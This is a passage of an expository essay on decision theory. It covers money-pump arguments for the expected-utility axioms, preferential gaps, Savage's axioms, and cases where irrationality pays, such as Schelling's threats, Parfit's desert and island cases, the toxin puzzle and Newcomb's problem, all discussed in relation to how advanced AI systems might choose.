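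The policy needs a small correction to account for bad luck. Suppose the agent turns down X for a more promising gamble, loses the gamble, and is left with something worse than X. If someone then offers it a slightly worse version of X, the original policy would make it refuse, which would be silly. Thornley accepted the point and restricted the policy to cases where the agent has learned nothing new since turning X down.

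Gustafsson's second money pump is meant to force the agent into a loss. He argues that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. A is no longer available at the second step, so taking A-minus then can't be irrational. But giving up A and then taking A-minus is irrational as a whole, so the mistake must be giving up A. From this he derives a general rule against moving from A to a choice between B and A-minus, and he builds a decision tree in which an agent that has preference gaps and obeys the rule must lose. Thornley objects that Gustafsson's principle about rationality is doubtful as a prediction about machines. An AI system can remember what it turned down, and if remembering protects it from losses, we have no reason to assume that it will forget.

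### Do the theorems exist?

Thornley's title annoyed people. Shah thought Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was odd because it required a theorem to show, with no other premises, that an agent that avoids dominated strategies maximises expected utility. Every theorem has premises, and people rarely list them all when describing one in English. Shah agreed that a writer should mention a premise if leaving it out would mislead the reader, but he thought the important premise was that the AI system has goals at all.

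Shah and Thornley agreed about what each theorem states but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. Thornley has the stronger case on the argument about AI. A theorem that assumes complete and transitive preferences doesn't help show that advanced systems will have them, however we define "coherence".

Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing step. He wrote that whenever an agent can't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, and the agent would have no reason to object. Thornley's policy answers this, because the agent does object to a swap that would leave it with something worse than an option it has turned down. Yudkowsky also asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that is incoherent but not dominated. He added that the agent must not pass up free money either, since "Things are dominated when they forego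 free money".

An earlier suggestion by the AI researcher John Wentworth does not meet that demand. He proposed that an agent with gaps should trade only when it strictly prefers what is on offer. This protects it from losing the dollar, but it can also make it miss a free one. If the agent could swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg plus a dollar, it would refuse the first swap. Thornley's policy on its own would permit the first swap but not require it.

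Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness does succeed for his purpose, which is to model what an AI system does. Thornley asks instead whether the system really decides by maximising expected utility. Bales doesn't develop his suspicion, but one possible reason for it came up in the replies to Thornley. An agent that refuses anything worse than an option it has already turned down may come to look, from outside, as if it had complete preferences. For example, once it has given up the album for the egg, it will refuse the album minus a dollar. Thornley answered that it could still lack a preference between the egg and the album plus a dollar. After enough varied choices, the agent would have to act as if its preferences were complete, but it might take a very long time to reach that point, or never reach it.

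### Petersen's rule and the gains from filling gaps

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns the idea behind Thornley's policy into a formal rule. Petersen distinguishes money pumps that an agent's preferences compel it to follow from those they only allow. An agent that never falls into the first kind is unexploitable. He calls an agent invulnerable if it also avoids the second kind, and so never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

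Petersen replaces transitivity with a weaker requirement, that the agent's preferences contain no cycle of "at least as good as" that includes a strict preference. This excludes the coffee drinker but allows an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z but has a gap between X and Z. He proves that an agent meeting this requirement can't be exploited under certainty, even if it looks only one step ahead.

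To make the agent invulnerable, Petersen adds a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent compares whole plans and discards any that is worse than another, or exactly as good as one already discarded. Among the remaining plans, it avoids any that were worse than a plan available earlier. Petersen proves that an agent which follows this rule and works backwards from the end of the decision tree never ends up with a dominated plan, even when it is uncertain about what will happen. For an agent that makes a fresh plan at each step, he proves the same for cases where the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

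Petersen was answering Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that agents with gaps end up playing dominated strategies. Their idea is easiest to see with chance involved. Imagine a charity that cares about health and education and has no exchange rate between them. Next year it will receive one of two offers, each with a 50 per cent chance. One would add 3 units of health and cost 1 unit of education. The other would add 3 units of education and cost 1 of health. The charity has a gap between each offer and the status quo. If it refuses whichever offer comes, it gains nothing. If it commits to accepting either, it gains on average

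½ × (3, −1) + ½ × (−1, 3) = (1, 1),

which is one unit of each. Refusing both is worse for health and for education. So the charity does better if it fills in its gap and behaves as though a unit of health were worth about a unit of education.

Wentworth pictures an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. For the charity, the health member and the education member would both gain by making a deal in advance. In his exchange with Petersen, he suggested that a single agent with the same gaps would precommit to act the same way, though he said he had never worked through the mathematics.

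Petersen's rule lets the charity take the gain. The charity compares the average results of four plans: accept either offer (1, 1), accept only the first (1.5, −0.5), accept only the second (−0.5, 1.5), or accept neither (0, 0). The rule excludes the last plan because it is worse than the first. The charity can't rank the other three and may follow any of them. Each is best under some exchange rate, so someone who watched the charity carry out its plan could describe it as a maximiser with that exchange rate. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006) gives a general result of this kind. If we drop completeness from a standard set of axioms, the agent's preferences correspond to a set of expected utilities instead of one.

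The remaining dispute is about what counts as filling a gap. Wentworth thought Petersen had only moved the gap-filling to the beginning, since the agent picks a plan arbitrarily and from then on acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replied that this misdescribes the agent's preferences, because the agent might choose differently if it faced the same choice again. No complete ranking fits an agent that might take the egg one day and the album the next, whether or not the egg comes with the extra dollar, but always prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg without it.

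Both are right, but about different questions. An engineer can often predict what a system will do once it is under way by modelling it as a maximiser, but needs to know about its preferential gaps to tell which outcomes it is willing to accept. This matters in practice because Thornley hopes that preferential gaps could make AI systems accept being switched off.

Petersen also asks whether gaps in the agent's preferences would disappear over time if it kept facing choices it had never considered. Some might, but others could remain. Suppose its options fall into groups, and it can compare options within a group but not across groups. Then however many choices it makes, its preferences won't determine which group's best option to choose.

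Uncertainty raises another problem for agents with gaps in their preferences. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone then puts a dollar in the left box. An agent that takes the right box gets either the album when it could have had the egg and a dollar, or the egg when it could have had the album and a dollar. In both cases, it has no preference between what it gets and what it could have had. But the left box offers the same chances of the egg and the album, plus a dollar. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the agent must prefer the left box. This requirement is plausible, but the agent could violate it without suffering a sure loss.

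### A hundred tickets

Independence is harder to satisfy than it looks, as the economist Maurice Allais showed in the 1950s with two choices like the following. A dealer draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the prize depends on the number.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| First choice, risky | nothing | £5 million | £1 million |
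| Second choice, safe | £1 million | £1 million | nothing |
| Second choice, risky | nothing | £5 million | nothing |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky option in the second. But the two choices differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever option one takes. No utility function fits this pattern. Taking the safe option first requires

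0.11 × U(£1m) > 0.10 × U(£5m) + 0.01 × U(nothing),

and taking the risky option second requires the opposite.

To see whether this leads to a loss, we can spread the second choice over time. The dealer first announces whether the ticket is one of the first eleven, and only later reveals its number. Suppose an agent prefers the risky prize before the announcement, but would prefer a certain million to a 10-in-11 chance of five million if it heard that the ticket was one of the first eleven. The agent starts with the safe prize. Before the announcement, the dealer offers to swap it for the risky one for a charge of £100. If the ticket is one of the first eleven, he will offer to swap it back for another £100.

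A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best at each moment, without considering whether it will follow through. It pays £100 for the risky prize. If the ticket is one of the first eleven, it pays another £100 to change back and ends up with the safe prize less £200. Otherwise it wins nothing and loses £100. Whatever the ticket, it would have done better to refuse both trades.

A sophisticated chooser reasons backwards. It predicts that it would switch back after the announcement, so it refuses the first exchange, which would only cost it money. It avoids the loss by giving up the prize it prefers.

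The dealer can still profit from the sophisticated chooser's foresight. Suppose he now gives it the risky prize for free, along with the right to swap that prize for the safe one after the announcement. He then offers to cancel that right for £100, paid at once. The chooser knows that it would use the right and end up with the safe prize, so it pays the £100 to cancel the right. It now has the risky prize less £100, but it could have had the risky prize for free by keeping the right and not using it. Gustafsson relies on upfront payments of this kind to exploit agents that plan backwards.

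Whether this is self-defeat depends on which plans count as available to the agent. Keeping the right and not using it would have been better by £100 on every ticket, so the agent's plan is dominated if that alternative was available. But the agent correctly believes that it would not have carried out the alternative. If we count only plans that the agent would carry out, it chose the best one and did not violate the weak rationality assumption.

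A resolute chooser makes the best plan at the start and carries it out. It takes the free risky prize, keeps its £100, and turns down the certain million after the announcement. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this approach in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). It avoids both of the dealer's traps, but the agent has to turn down something it would prefer if it considered the choice afresh. Thornley's policy doesn't have this drawback. The agent with the egg and the album has a gap in its preferences, so it can take either one without acting against a preference.

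In a 1988 paper, the economist Peter Hammond assumed that an agent at any point in a decision tree should choose as it would if the tree began there. If the agent's initial plans must also agree with those later choices, its preferences must satisfy independence. Gustafsson accepts a similar principle and rejects resolute choice.

Mark Machina, another economist, replied in 1989 that an agent which breaks independence has no reason to accept Hammond's assumption. He describes a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Abigail wins, but Benjamin argues that his mother should toss again, because she still prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat outright. She answers that he has had his chance. Her preferences haven't changed, but they take the first toss into account. Similarly, an agent might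 care that it had already faced an 89 per cent risk of getting nothing, and so might still want the risky prize after the announcement.

On Machina's view, the agent doesn't act against its preferences. So avoiding sure losses requires agents to satisfy the independence axiom only if they ignore past risks and earlier plans. Whether an AI system would ignore them depends on how it makes decisions. The principle that it should ignore them is much stronger than the weak rationality assumption.

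### A penny for any risk

An agent that violates continuity will pay for something most of us would regard as trivial, but it needn't suffer a sure loss. Suppose it prefers £2 to £1 and £1 to death, and would take £1 over any gamble between £2 and death, however small the chance of dying. If it also prefers £1.99 to £1, then by transitivity it prefers a certain £1.99 to £2 with any risk of death.

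It will therefore pay a penny to remove any risk of dying, whether the risk is 10 per cent, 1 per cent, one in a million or one in a trillion. Bales, who takes the argument from Gustafsson, calls this quasi-exploitation. Each payment gets the agent something it wants, a lower risk of dying, and leaves it worse off only if it would have survived anyway.

By repeating the offer many times, we could take a great deal of the agent's money, but the agent would get a real reduction in the risk of the outcome it most wants to avoid. Whether this is foolish depends on whether we think anything can matter so much more than money. According to Bales, nobody has given a money-pump argument for continuity, and he sees no clear reason why advanced AI systems would have to avoid this behaviour.

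If an agent keeps the other three axioms, we can often still describe it with a list of utilities instead of a single one. The agent compares options by the first number, say the chance of survival, and looks at the second only to break ties. Such an agent might behave very differently from an expected utility maximiser. For example, a system that ranked safety first would spend its whole budget on tiny reductions in risk before it did anything else.

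### When the axioms miss an improvement

Besides asking whether avoiding losses leads to the axioms, one can ask whether the axioms guarantee that an agent avoids dominated choices. In 2026 Shuo Li published a result, proved with Jingni Yang, showing that one famous set of axioms does not guarantee this.

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed seven axioms for an agent's preferences between acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, but Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from these preferences. According to *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017), an agent that obeys all seven axioms behaves as if it maximised expected utility, with a unique probability for every set of states.

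These probabilities need only be finitely additive. This means that if no two events on a finite list can both happen, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. The rule need not hold for an infinite list, so an event can have probability one half even if it divides into infinitely many pieces that each have probability zero.

*Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts EU Maxima* (Li, 2026) uses such an event, E, with pieces E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on. One act pays £10 in every state. A second act also pays £10 outside E, but pays £10 plus £1/*n* on the *n*th piece of E, so the extra is £1 on E₁, 50p on E₂ and a third of a pound on E₃. The second act is better in every state in E and worse in none, so it dominates the first.

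The improvement adds no expected utility. Suppose for simplicity that each pound is worth one unit of utility. The first 99 pieces together have probability zero, so the extra money on them adds nothing. The bonus on each remaining piece is at most a penny, so the expected gain is at most half a penny. If we set aside the first 999 pieces instead, the same reasoning shows that the gain is at most a twentieth of a penny. By setting aside enough pieces, we can show that the gain is smaller than any positive amount, so it must be zero. An agent that obeys Savage's axioms is therefore indifferent between the two acts.

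Savage's axioms guarantee that the better act ranks at least as high, but they allow a tie. His seventh axiom, which *On rereading Savage* (2021) calls strong dominance, extends his theory to acts with infinitely many different outcomes. Baccelli and Hartmann note that this axiom matters only for such acts, and the improved act in this example is one of them. Peter Wakker proved in 1993 that such a tie can't occur if an act has only finitely many outcomes.

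Countable additivity rules out this mechanism. It extends the addition rule to infinite lists, so the probability of E would have to equal the sum of its pieces' probabilities, which is zero. An event with a probability of one half therefore could not consist entirely of such zero-probability pieces, and a bonus in every state of the event would add a positive amount of expected utility.

Li points out a drawback of this repair, which is that Savage wanted to assign a probability to every set of states, and his theory can't do this with countably additive probabilities. Mathematicians usually accept this limit and assign probabilities only to a large family of well-behaved sets. Someone could instead keep all of Savage's events and add an axiom that requires strict preference for dominating acts, but that axiom would conflict with Savage's seven. When the set of states is countably infinite,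 the conflict follows from ordinary mathematics. For larger infinite sets, the proof also uses the axiom of constructibility, an additional axiom of set theory. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, a 2026 conference paper on the same construction, lists other ways to block it, including limits on the acts, outcomes or states.

The result weakens the claim that avoiding dominated choices simply amounts to following expected utility theory, because Savage's own version of the theory permits an act that the weak rationality assumption forbids. But the result isn't a money pump, and an agent could deal with any single tie by choosing the dominating act. It also has little bearing on how real machines behave, since they distinguish only finitely many outcomes.

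### What avoiding sure losses requires

The table assumes that the agent's preferences stay fixed and that it might actually meet the trades in question.

| Requirement | Does avoiding sure losses force it? | Main condition or exception |
|---|---|---|
| No cycles of strict preference | Yes, by Shah's theorem | The agent will pay for each step |
| Beliefs that obey the laws of probability | Yes | The agent bets at the odds its beliefs imply |
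| Full transitivity | Only in part | A violation that involves a gap may do no harm if the agent foresees the trades |
| Completeness | No | The agent must look ahead and remember what it turned down |
| Taking the box with the extra dollar | No | Francis and Gustafsson defend it on other grounds |
| Independence | Not in general | It follows if the agent must treat each choice as if the past had never happened |
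| Continuity | No | A violation can mean paying a fixed price to avoid ever smaller risks |
| Maximising expected utility | No | It requires all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms |

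## Can it pay to be irrational?

Someone who knows an agent's preferences can take its money if those preferences are inconsistent. But this knowledge can also help them exploit a perfectly consistent agent. If others can see that an agent never acts against its own goals, they can threaten it with confidence, and they won't trust it to keep a promise that it would gain by breaking. Economists and philosophers have used cases like these to argue that irrationality can serve an agent's goals. If they are right, a capable agent might have good reason to violate the weak rationality assumption.

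### Threats that don't work on a madman

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that being rational isn't always an advantage to someone facing a threat, especially if he can't hide that he is rational. A threat gives the victim a reason to comply, so it fails if he can't hear it, can't do what the threatener wants, or doesn't respond to reasons. Schelling had heard that patients in mental hospitals often seem to understand this. A patient who appears ready to cut a vein in his own arm is hard to discipline and may get his way. Schelling concluded that it may be "perfectly rational to wish oneself not altogether rational".

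Most of Schelling's examples don't involve irrationality, though. In a secret ballot, a voter can't prove how she voted, so nobody gains by threatening her. Schelling says a man might evade extortion equally well by drugging his brain, moving somewhere remote, having a court impound his assets, or breaking the hand he signs cheques with. Only the drug damages his judgement. The other methods reduce his options, but he can still choose the best of those that remain. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his later book *Arms and Influence*, describes how Xenophon, expecting an attack, placed his Greek soldiers with their backs to an impassable ravine. Fighting is the best chance for soldiers who can't run away, and an enemy who sees the ravine knows they will fight.

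Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives a purer case, which the philosopher calls Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery. A robber breaks into a father's house and hears him calling the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. The robber tells him to open the safe and hand over his gold within five minutes, or he will start shooting the children. If the father opens the safe, the robber will probably kill the whole family so that they can't describe his car. If the father refuses, the robber will probably shoot a child to show that he means it.

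The father remembers Schelling's book and drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He reels about the room, telling the robber that he loves his children and so wants them killed. When the robber tortures him, he says it is agony and asks for more. No threat will now get the safe open, so the robber can only flee. In this state the father is also less likely to note the number of the robber's car, which gives the robber less reason to kill him.

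Parfit thinks that taking the drug was rational on any plausible theory, and that the father then acted very irrationally. But his behaviour violates the weak rationality assumption only if he still knows what he is doing. If the drug stops him from understanding his own words, he isn't knowingly choosing anything. If he understands them and asks for his children's deaths while still wanting them to live, he is defeating his own goals, even though this makes his family safer.

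Madness is a crude defence, because someone who can't respond to threats may not respond to anything else. The father in Parfit's example might have hurt his children himself, and the risk was small only because he had no gun. Schelling was also wary of governments using this defence. When Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman in 1959 that Soviet rockets would "fly automatically" if tanks went into Berlin, the outburst may have frightened some people. But Schelling thought that becoming fanatical or impetuous would be a great sacrifice to make for convincing threats. He preferred to use Xenophon's method and arrange matters so that a country couldn't avoid responding.

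### The angry farmer

Anger might work like the drug but do less damage. The economist Robert Frank developed this idea in his book *Passions within Reason*, which the science writer Matt Ridley (1996) discusses in *Virtue is a grace*. In one of Frank's examples, a farmer's neighbour lets his cattle stray into the farmer's wheat. A lawsuit would cost more than the wheat is worth, so a farmer who cares only about money won't sue, and the neighbour knows it.

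Suppose the cattle eat £500 worth of wheat every season, and a lawsuit would cost £800 and recover the £500. Suing would leave the farmer £800 down for the season, £300 worse off than if he did nothing. But if he is known for his temper, the neighbour expects him to sue anyway and has a reason to mend the fence. The neighbour may still test him sometimes. The farmer's temper saves him money if it keeps the cattle out in more than three seasons out of eight. At exactly three, he would lose £800 in each of the other five, which is £4,000, the same as losing £500 in all eight.

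Guilt can help in a similar way. Two friends want to open a restaurant, but the cook could lie about the cost of food, and the bookkeeper could falsify the accounts. If each cares only about profit, neither should trust the other, and they won't open it. If each knows that the other would feel too guilty to cheat, they can go into business.

But it isn't clear that the angry farmer is irrational. He wants to punish his neighbour, and he pays £300 to do it. That is a waste only if he should care about nothing but money. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) models tastes as developing because they help people commit to actions that will later look unattractive. On this account, people can benefit from having goals besides their own profit, and an AI system that could rewrite its goals might bargain better by adopting such goals. But none of these agents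 has to act against the goals it has at the time.

The advantage also depends on other people being able to tell what someone is like. Parfit points out that it may be best for people to seem trustworthy while secretly breaking promises whenever that benefits them. Frank answers that blushing may embarrass a liar at the time, but it makes people more willing to trust someone they know blushes. According to *Credible Threats* (2025), earlier work assumed that people making threats could commit to carrying them out. The paper instead uses anger and frustration to explain why a threat is credible.

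Ridley also mentions that the neurologist Antonio Damasio had twelve patients with damage to a small part of the prefrontal lobe. They had lost their emotions but not their general intelligence, and they couldn't hold down jobs or make up their minds. This suggests that people need emotions to run their lives, but it is weak evidence that being irrational helps, because someone who weighs up the facts without ever deciding is not a good example of a rational agent.

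### Promises and poison

Some cases don't depend on a change of goals. Parfit imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and promises her a large reward if she takes him home, where he keeps his money. He never does what he believes will be worse for him, and he can't lie convincingly. Once he is home, paying her would only cost him money. Both of them know that he wouldn't pay, so she leaves him in the desert.

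If a night in the desert is as bad for him as losing £1,000, and the reward is £100, he would end up £900 better off as someone who keeps his promises. He can't simply decide to pay, because he can't decide to do something he knows he won't do when the time comes.

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case without the stranger or the promise. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you have it, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning. You are then free to change your mind and not drink. You may not hire someone to punish you for backing out, have a hypnotist implant the intention, or use any similar trick.

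A million dollars is worth a day's illness, so you would happily drink the toxin if you had to. But by the afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking can't change that. If you know at midnight that you will reason this way, you don't intend to drink, so you don't get the money. Kavka argues that intentions depend on reasons for acting, and the money gives you a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. He compares intending with believing, since you can't believe that it is raining just because someone pays you to, and you can't intend whatever you like either.

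Kavka had found a similar problem in nuclear deterrence. His 1978 paper *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* describes a nation that believes it can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate, and that the threat will work only if it really intends to retaliate. If the threat fails, retaliating will kill a great many people and save nobody. The nation has a strong reason to form the intention but would have no such reason to act on it.

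### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick made Newcomb's problem famous in 1969. A predictor that is nearly always right about people's choices offers you two boxes, one open and one closed. You can take both boxes or only the closed one. The open box contains $1,000. The closed box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The predictor has already made its prediction and left.

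| | The closed box holds $1,000,000 | The closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make. If you take one box, there is a 99 per cent chance that it expected this. If you take both, there is only a 1 per cent chance that it made a mistake and left you the million. The averages are

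one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

Taking one box earns $979,000 more on average. If the predictor is right with probability *r*, one box has the higher average when 1,000,000*r* is more than 1,000,000(1 − *r*) + 1,000. This is true whenever *r* is above 50.05 per cent, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance.

But the money is already in the closed box or it isn't. Let *p* be your credence that it is there. You can't change what is in the box now, so you could also calculate

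one box: *p* × $1,000,000

both boxes: *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Now taking both boxes is $1,000 better whatever *p* is.

The two calculations use different probabilities. The formula for expected utility, EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*, *a*), gives the second result if the states *s* are the possible contents of the box. Evidential decision theory replaces Cr(*s*) with Cr(*s* | *a*), the agent's credence in *s* given that it does *a*, which gives the first result. An evidential decision theorist treats her choice as evidence about what is in the box, while a causal decision theorist considers only what her choice would bring about.

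Taking only the closed box looks like a dominated choice, which is awkward for the weak rationality assumption. Whatever is in the closed box, you would be $1,000 richer if you also took the open one. Yet people who take only the closed box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while those who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.

### Two ways for a theory to defeat itself

Parfit asked whether such cases refute the theories of rationality they seem to count against. He considered the self-interest theory, on which each person's one supremely rational aim is for his own life to go as well as possible. A theory is indirectly self-defeating for someone if trying to achieve the aims it gives him would make him achieve them less well overall. It is directly self-defeating for him if successfully following it is certain to make him achieve those aims less well than he would by not following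 it.

The self-interest theory is indirectly self-defeating for the man in the desert, and for a writer Parfit calls Kate. Kate thinks only happiness matters to how well her life goes, but her strongest desire is to write good books. She sometimes works until she collapses and is depressed for a while, and she knows this is bad for her. If she cared less about her books, she would stop overworking, but her work would bore her and she would be less happy overall. She is therefore better off with a desire that sometimes makes her act against her own interests.

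Parfit sets aside people who do badly because they are bad at working out what is good for them, such as a thief who keeps misjudging whether the police will catch him. Shortcuts that save thinking are also a separate question, since neither Kate nor the man in the desert does badly through lack of thought.

For a single person, the self-interest theory can't be directly self-defeating. If you follow it successfully, you do the best you can for yourself, so no other action would have been better for you. The same is true of a series of actions, since the theory gives you the same aim throughout your life.

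A group can do better if its members act irrationally. In Parfit's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police question two people separately about a joint crime. If both confess, each gets ten years in prison, and if both stay silent, each gets two. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets twelve. Whatever the other does, each saves himself two years by confessing. So two people who both follow the self-interest theory get ten years each, when they could have had two. This doesn't show that either prisoner acted against his own goals, because neither could choose for both of them. The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the dilemma is really two Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner.

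Parfit denies that indirect self-defeat shows a theory to be false. Under the self-interest theory, Kate should do whatever would be best for her, which includes keeping her strong desire to write good books. She doesn't have to become someone who never acts against her own interests. The man in the desert never acts against his own interests, and under the theory he should change that if he can. If he could change but doesn't, he is failing to follow the theory. Parfit compares such people to a patient who dies because he refused to move to a healthier climate when his doctor told him to, a death for which the doctor can't be blamed.

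He allows that we might all be better off believing some other theory. Hypnotists might have to give us the new belief and make us forget why we wanted it. The self-interest theory could still be true, since a theory can be true even if believing it is bad for us.

*On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) objects that Parfit only moves the problem from actions to dispositions. People who fail to achieve a theory's aims by trying to act on it might fail for the same reason when they try to acquire the right disposition. If trying to fall asleep keeps an insomniac awake, trying to become someone who doesn't try may keep him awake too. The objection is fair for someone like him, but it doesn't apply to the father with the drug, who could change his disposition just by drinking it.

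### A rational decision to become irrational

Parfit answers the puzzle by arguing that it can be rational to make yourself irrational, but that what you do afterwards is still irrational. He calls this rational irrationality. Kate can say that her exhausting weeks come with a desire that makes her happier overall. She acts irrationally in those weeks, but getting rid of the desire would also have been irrational, so she can't avoid acting irrationally at some point.

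Acting on a disposition can be irrational even if the agent had good reason to acquire it. The drugged father is one example, since begging a robber to kill your children doesn't become rational because taking the drug was a good idea. Parfit's second example is set on a desert island. You have a bomb that could blow up the island, and you have become someone who always carries out his threats. You force me to work for you by threatening to explode the bomb, which leaves my life barely worth living. I free myself by becoming, visibly, someone who always ignores threats, so you would now gain nothing by making one. But one day you forget that I have changed and threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. I refuse, and we both die.

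Some invented numbers show why each side has a point. Suppose a free life on the island is worth 100 to me, a slave's life 1 and death 0, and that there is a 1 per cent chance that you will forget and threaten me anyway. If I learn to ignore threats, I can expect 0.99 × 100 = 99, compared with 1 if I remain a slave, so I should learn to ignore them. But once you have demanded the coconut, refusing is worth 0, while giving in is worth at least 1, even if it makes me a slave again.

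Parfit thinks that I was right to change and that refusing was irrational. This view keeps the ordinary standard for judging actions, but it makes prediction harder. Parfit accepts that a rational agent may turn itself into one that knowingly does what is worse by its own standards, and the weak rationality assumption would be false of that agent from then on.

### Is the later act rational after all?

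In the 1980s, the philosopher David Gauthier rejected this separation of the plan from the act, arguing that if it is rational to make a threat, it is rational to carry it out. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, took a similar position on whether threats are legitimate, and described himself and Gauthier as thinking that carrying out such a threat needs no separate justification.

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) again begins with the aim that one's life should go as well as possible. Gauthier questions the natural assumption that the reasons for each action come directly from this aim. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh lists the principles Gauthier uses instead. It is rational to intend an action only if you can expect that it will be rational to do it. It is never rational to act on an intention if you expect that doing so will leave your life worse than if you had never had the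 intention.

The man in the desert passes this test. If he had never intended to pay the £100, he would have spent the night in the desert, which is worse than paying. So he can rationally pay, and he can sincerely promise to. By the same reasoning, someone can rationally drink the toxin, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither.

Threats differ from promises because an agent has to carry out a threat, at a loss to itself, only when the threat has failed. Suppose a nation would lose 100 in a nuclear attack and a further 50 if it retaliated. A sincere threat would cut the chance of an attack from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. The nation's expected loss is 0.01 × 150 = 1.5 with the threat and 0.20 × 100 = 20 without it. But if the attack comes, retaliating would leave the nation worse off than if it had never made the threat. On Gauthier's later view it shouldn't retaliate,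 so it can't rationally form the intention to, even though the intention would reduce its expected loss by 18.5. Gauthier can therefore defend keeping a promise at a loss, but he has to give up some of the most useful threats.

According to *Bombs and Coconuts* (Parfit 2001), Gauthier made a similar change because of the coconut case. He at first accepted that it would be rational for me to ignore the fatal threat, but later said that acting on a disposition is rational only while we still have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better. When you threaten to blow us up, I lose that reason, so I should hand over the coconut. This verdict is more sensible, but it weakens my protection, because if you can see that I will give in to any serious enough threat, you have a reason to threaten me again.

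Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares defend taking one box in Newcomb's problem with a different argument. In their functional decision theory, an agent treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure and picks the output that would have the best results everywhere that procedure is run. Two calculators of the same model show the same total for 317 + 485, though neither affects the other. A predictor that is accurate because it worked through your decision procedure is like the second calculator. If your procedure leads to taking one box, it gave the same answer when the predictor worked through it yesterday. So on their theory you should compare $990,000 with $11,000 and take one box.

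Functional decision theory uses the same arithmetic here as evidential decision theory, but the reasoning is different. Suppose the predictor bases its predictions only on star signs, and has a good record because most Leos happen to take one box. Your decision procedure played no part in its prediction, so under functional decision theory you should take both boxes.

The theories also differ if both boxes are open. Suppose you can see the million. Causal decision theorists would take both boxes. So would evidential decision theorists, because they can already see the million and their choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there. But a predictor that expects this will nearly always have left the million out. Functional decision theorists would take only the million, so the predictor would nearly always have put it there for them. They do better than evidential decision theorists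 in this version, but they have to leave $1,000 behind even though they can see that taking it wouldn't lose them the million.

Functional decision theory also requires the agent to consider what would have happened if its procedure had given a different answer. When the procedure is a fixed calculation, this is like asking what would be true if 317 + 485 were 803 instead of 802. There is no generally accepted account of how to answer such questions, so the theory is less precise than its rivals on the point where it differs from them.

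### Riches for the irrational

People who take both boxes usually say that the problem was set up to reward irrationality. In a dialogue by Yudkowsky on Read the Sequences, the two-boxer protests that it isn't his fault if the predictor rewards only people with irrational dispositions. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who helped develop causal decision theory, had given this reply in 1978. Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), arguing that two-boxers never had a choice about having the million dollars, because it wasn't in the box when they chose. On this view, a fair comparison would give two people identical boxes, and the one who took both would be $1,000 richer.

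Lewis did not think this settled the argument. He asked whether a predictor could reward irrationality whichever theory of rationality was true, and found that it couldn't do this to an evidential decision theorist, at least not without surprising her. Suppose the predictor announces that it has left a million dollars for anyone it expects to make the choice that is irrational by her standards. If that choice were taking one box, taking one box would be excellent evidence that the million was there, which would make it rational by her standards. The same goes for taking both boxes. If the two choices were exactly tied, neither would be irrational, so the predictor would leave nothing. Taking both would then be $1,000 better, so the choices can't be tied either, and the case is impossible.

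A one-boxer can consistently deny that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Lewis called the result a standoff. His argument works only if the chooser still regards her choice as evidence of whether the million is there, so she can't use it when both boxes are open.

The two-boxer also has to concede that his way of choosing foreseeably leaves him with less money. If, before the prediction, he could take a pill that would make him a one-boxer, he should, since he would end up with $979,000 more on average. He agrees with one-boxers about which sort of person it is better to be, but disagrees about what to do once the boxes have been filled.

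### Winning by definition

A choice can turn out well without being rational. Someone who spends her savings on lottery tickets and wins the jackpot has done better than her prudent neighbours, but she was lucky. If a billionaire were secretly waiting outside the burning hotel to rescue anyone who sang on a windowsill, the man who sat there singing would survive, but he still wouldn't have had a reason to sing. Yudkowsky has urged that rational agents should win, which is a useful warning to anyone who is proud of losing for good reasons, but it doesn't work as a definition of rationality.

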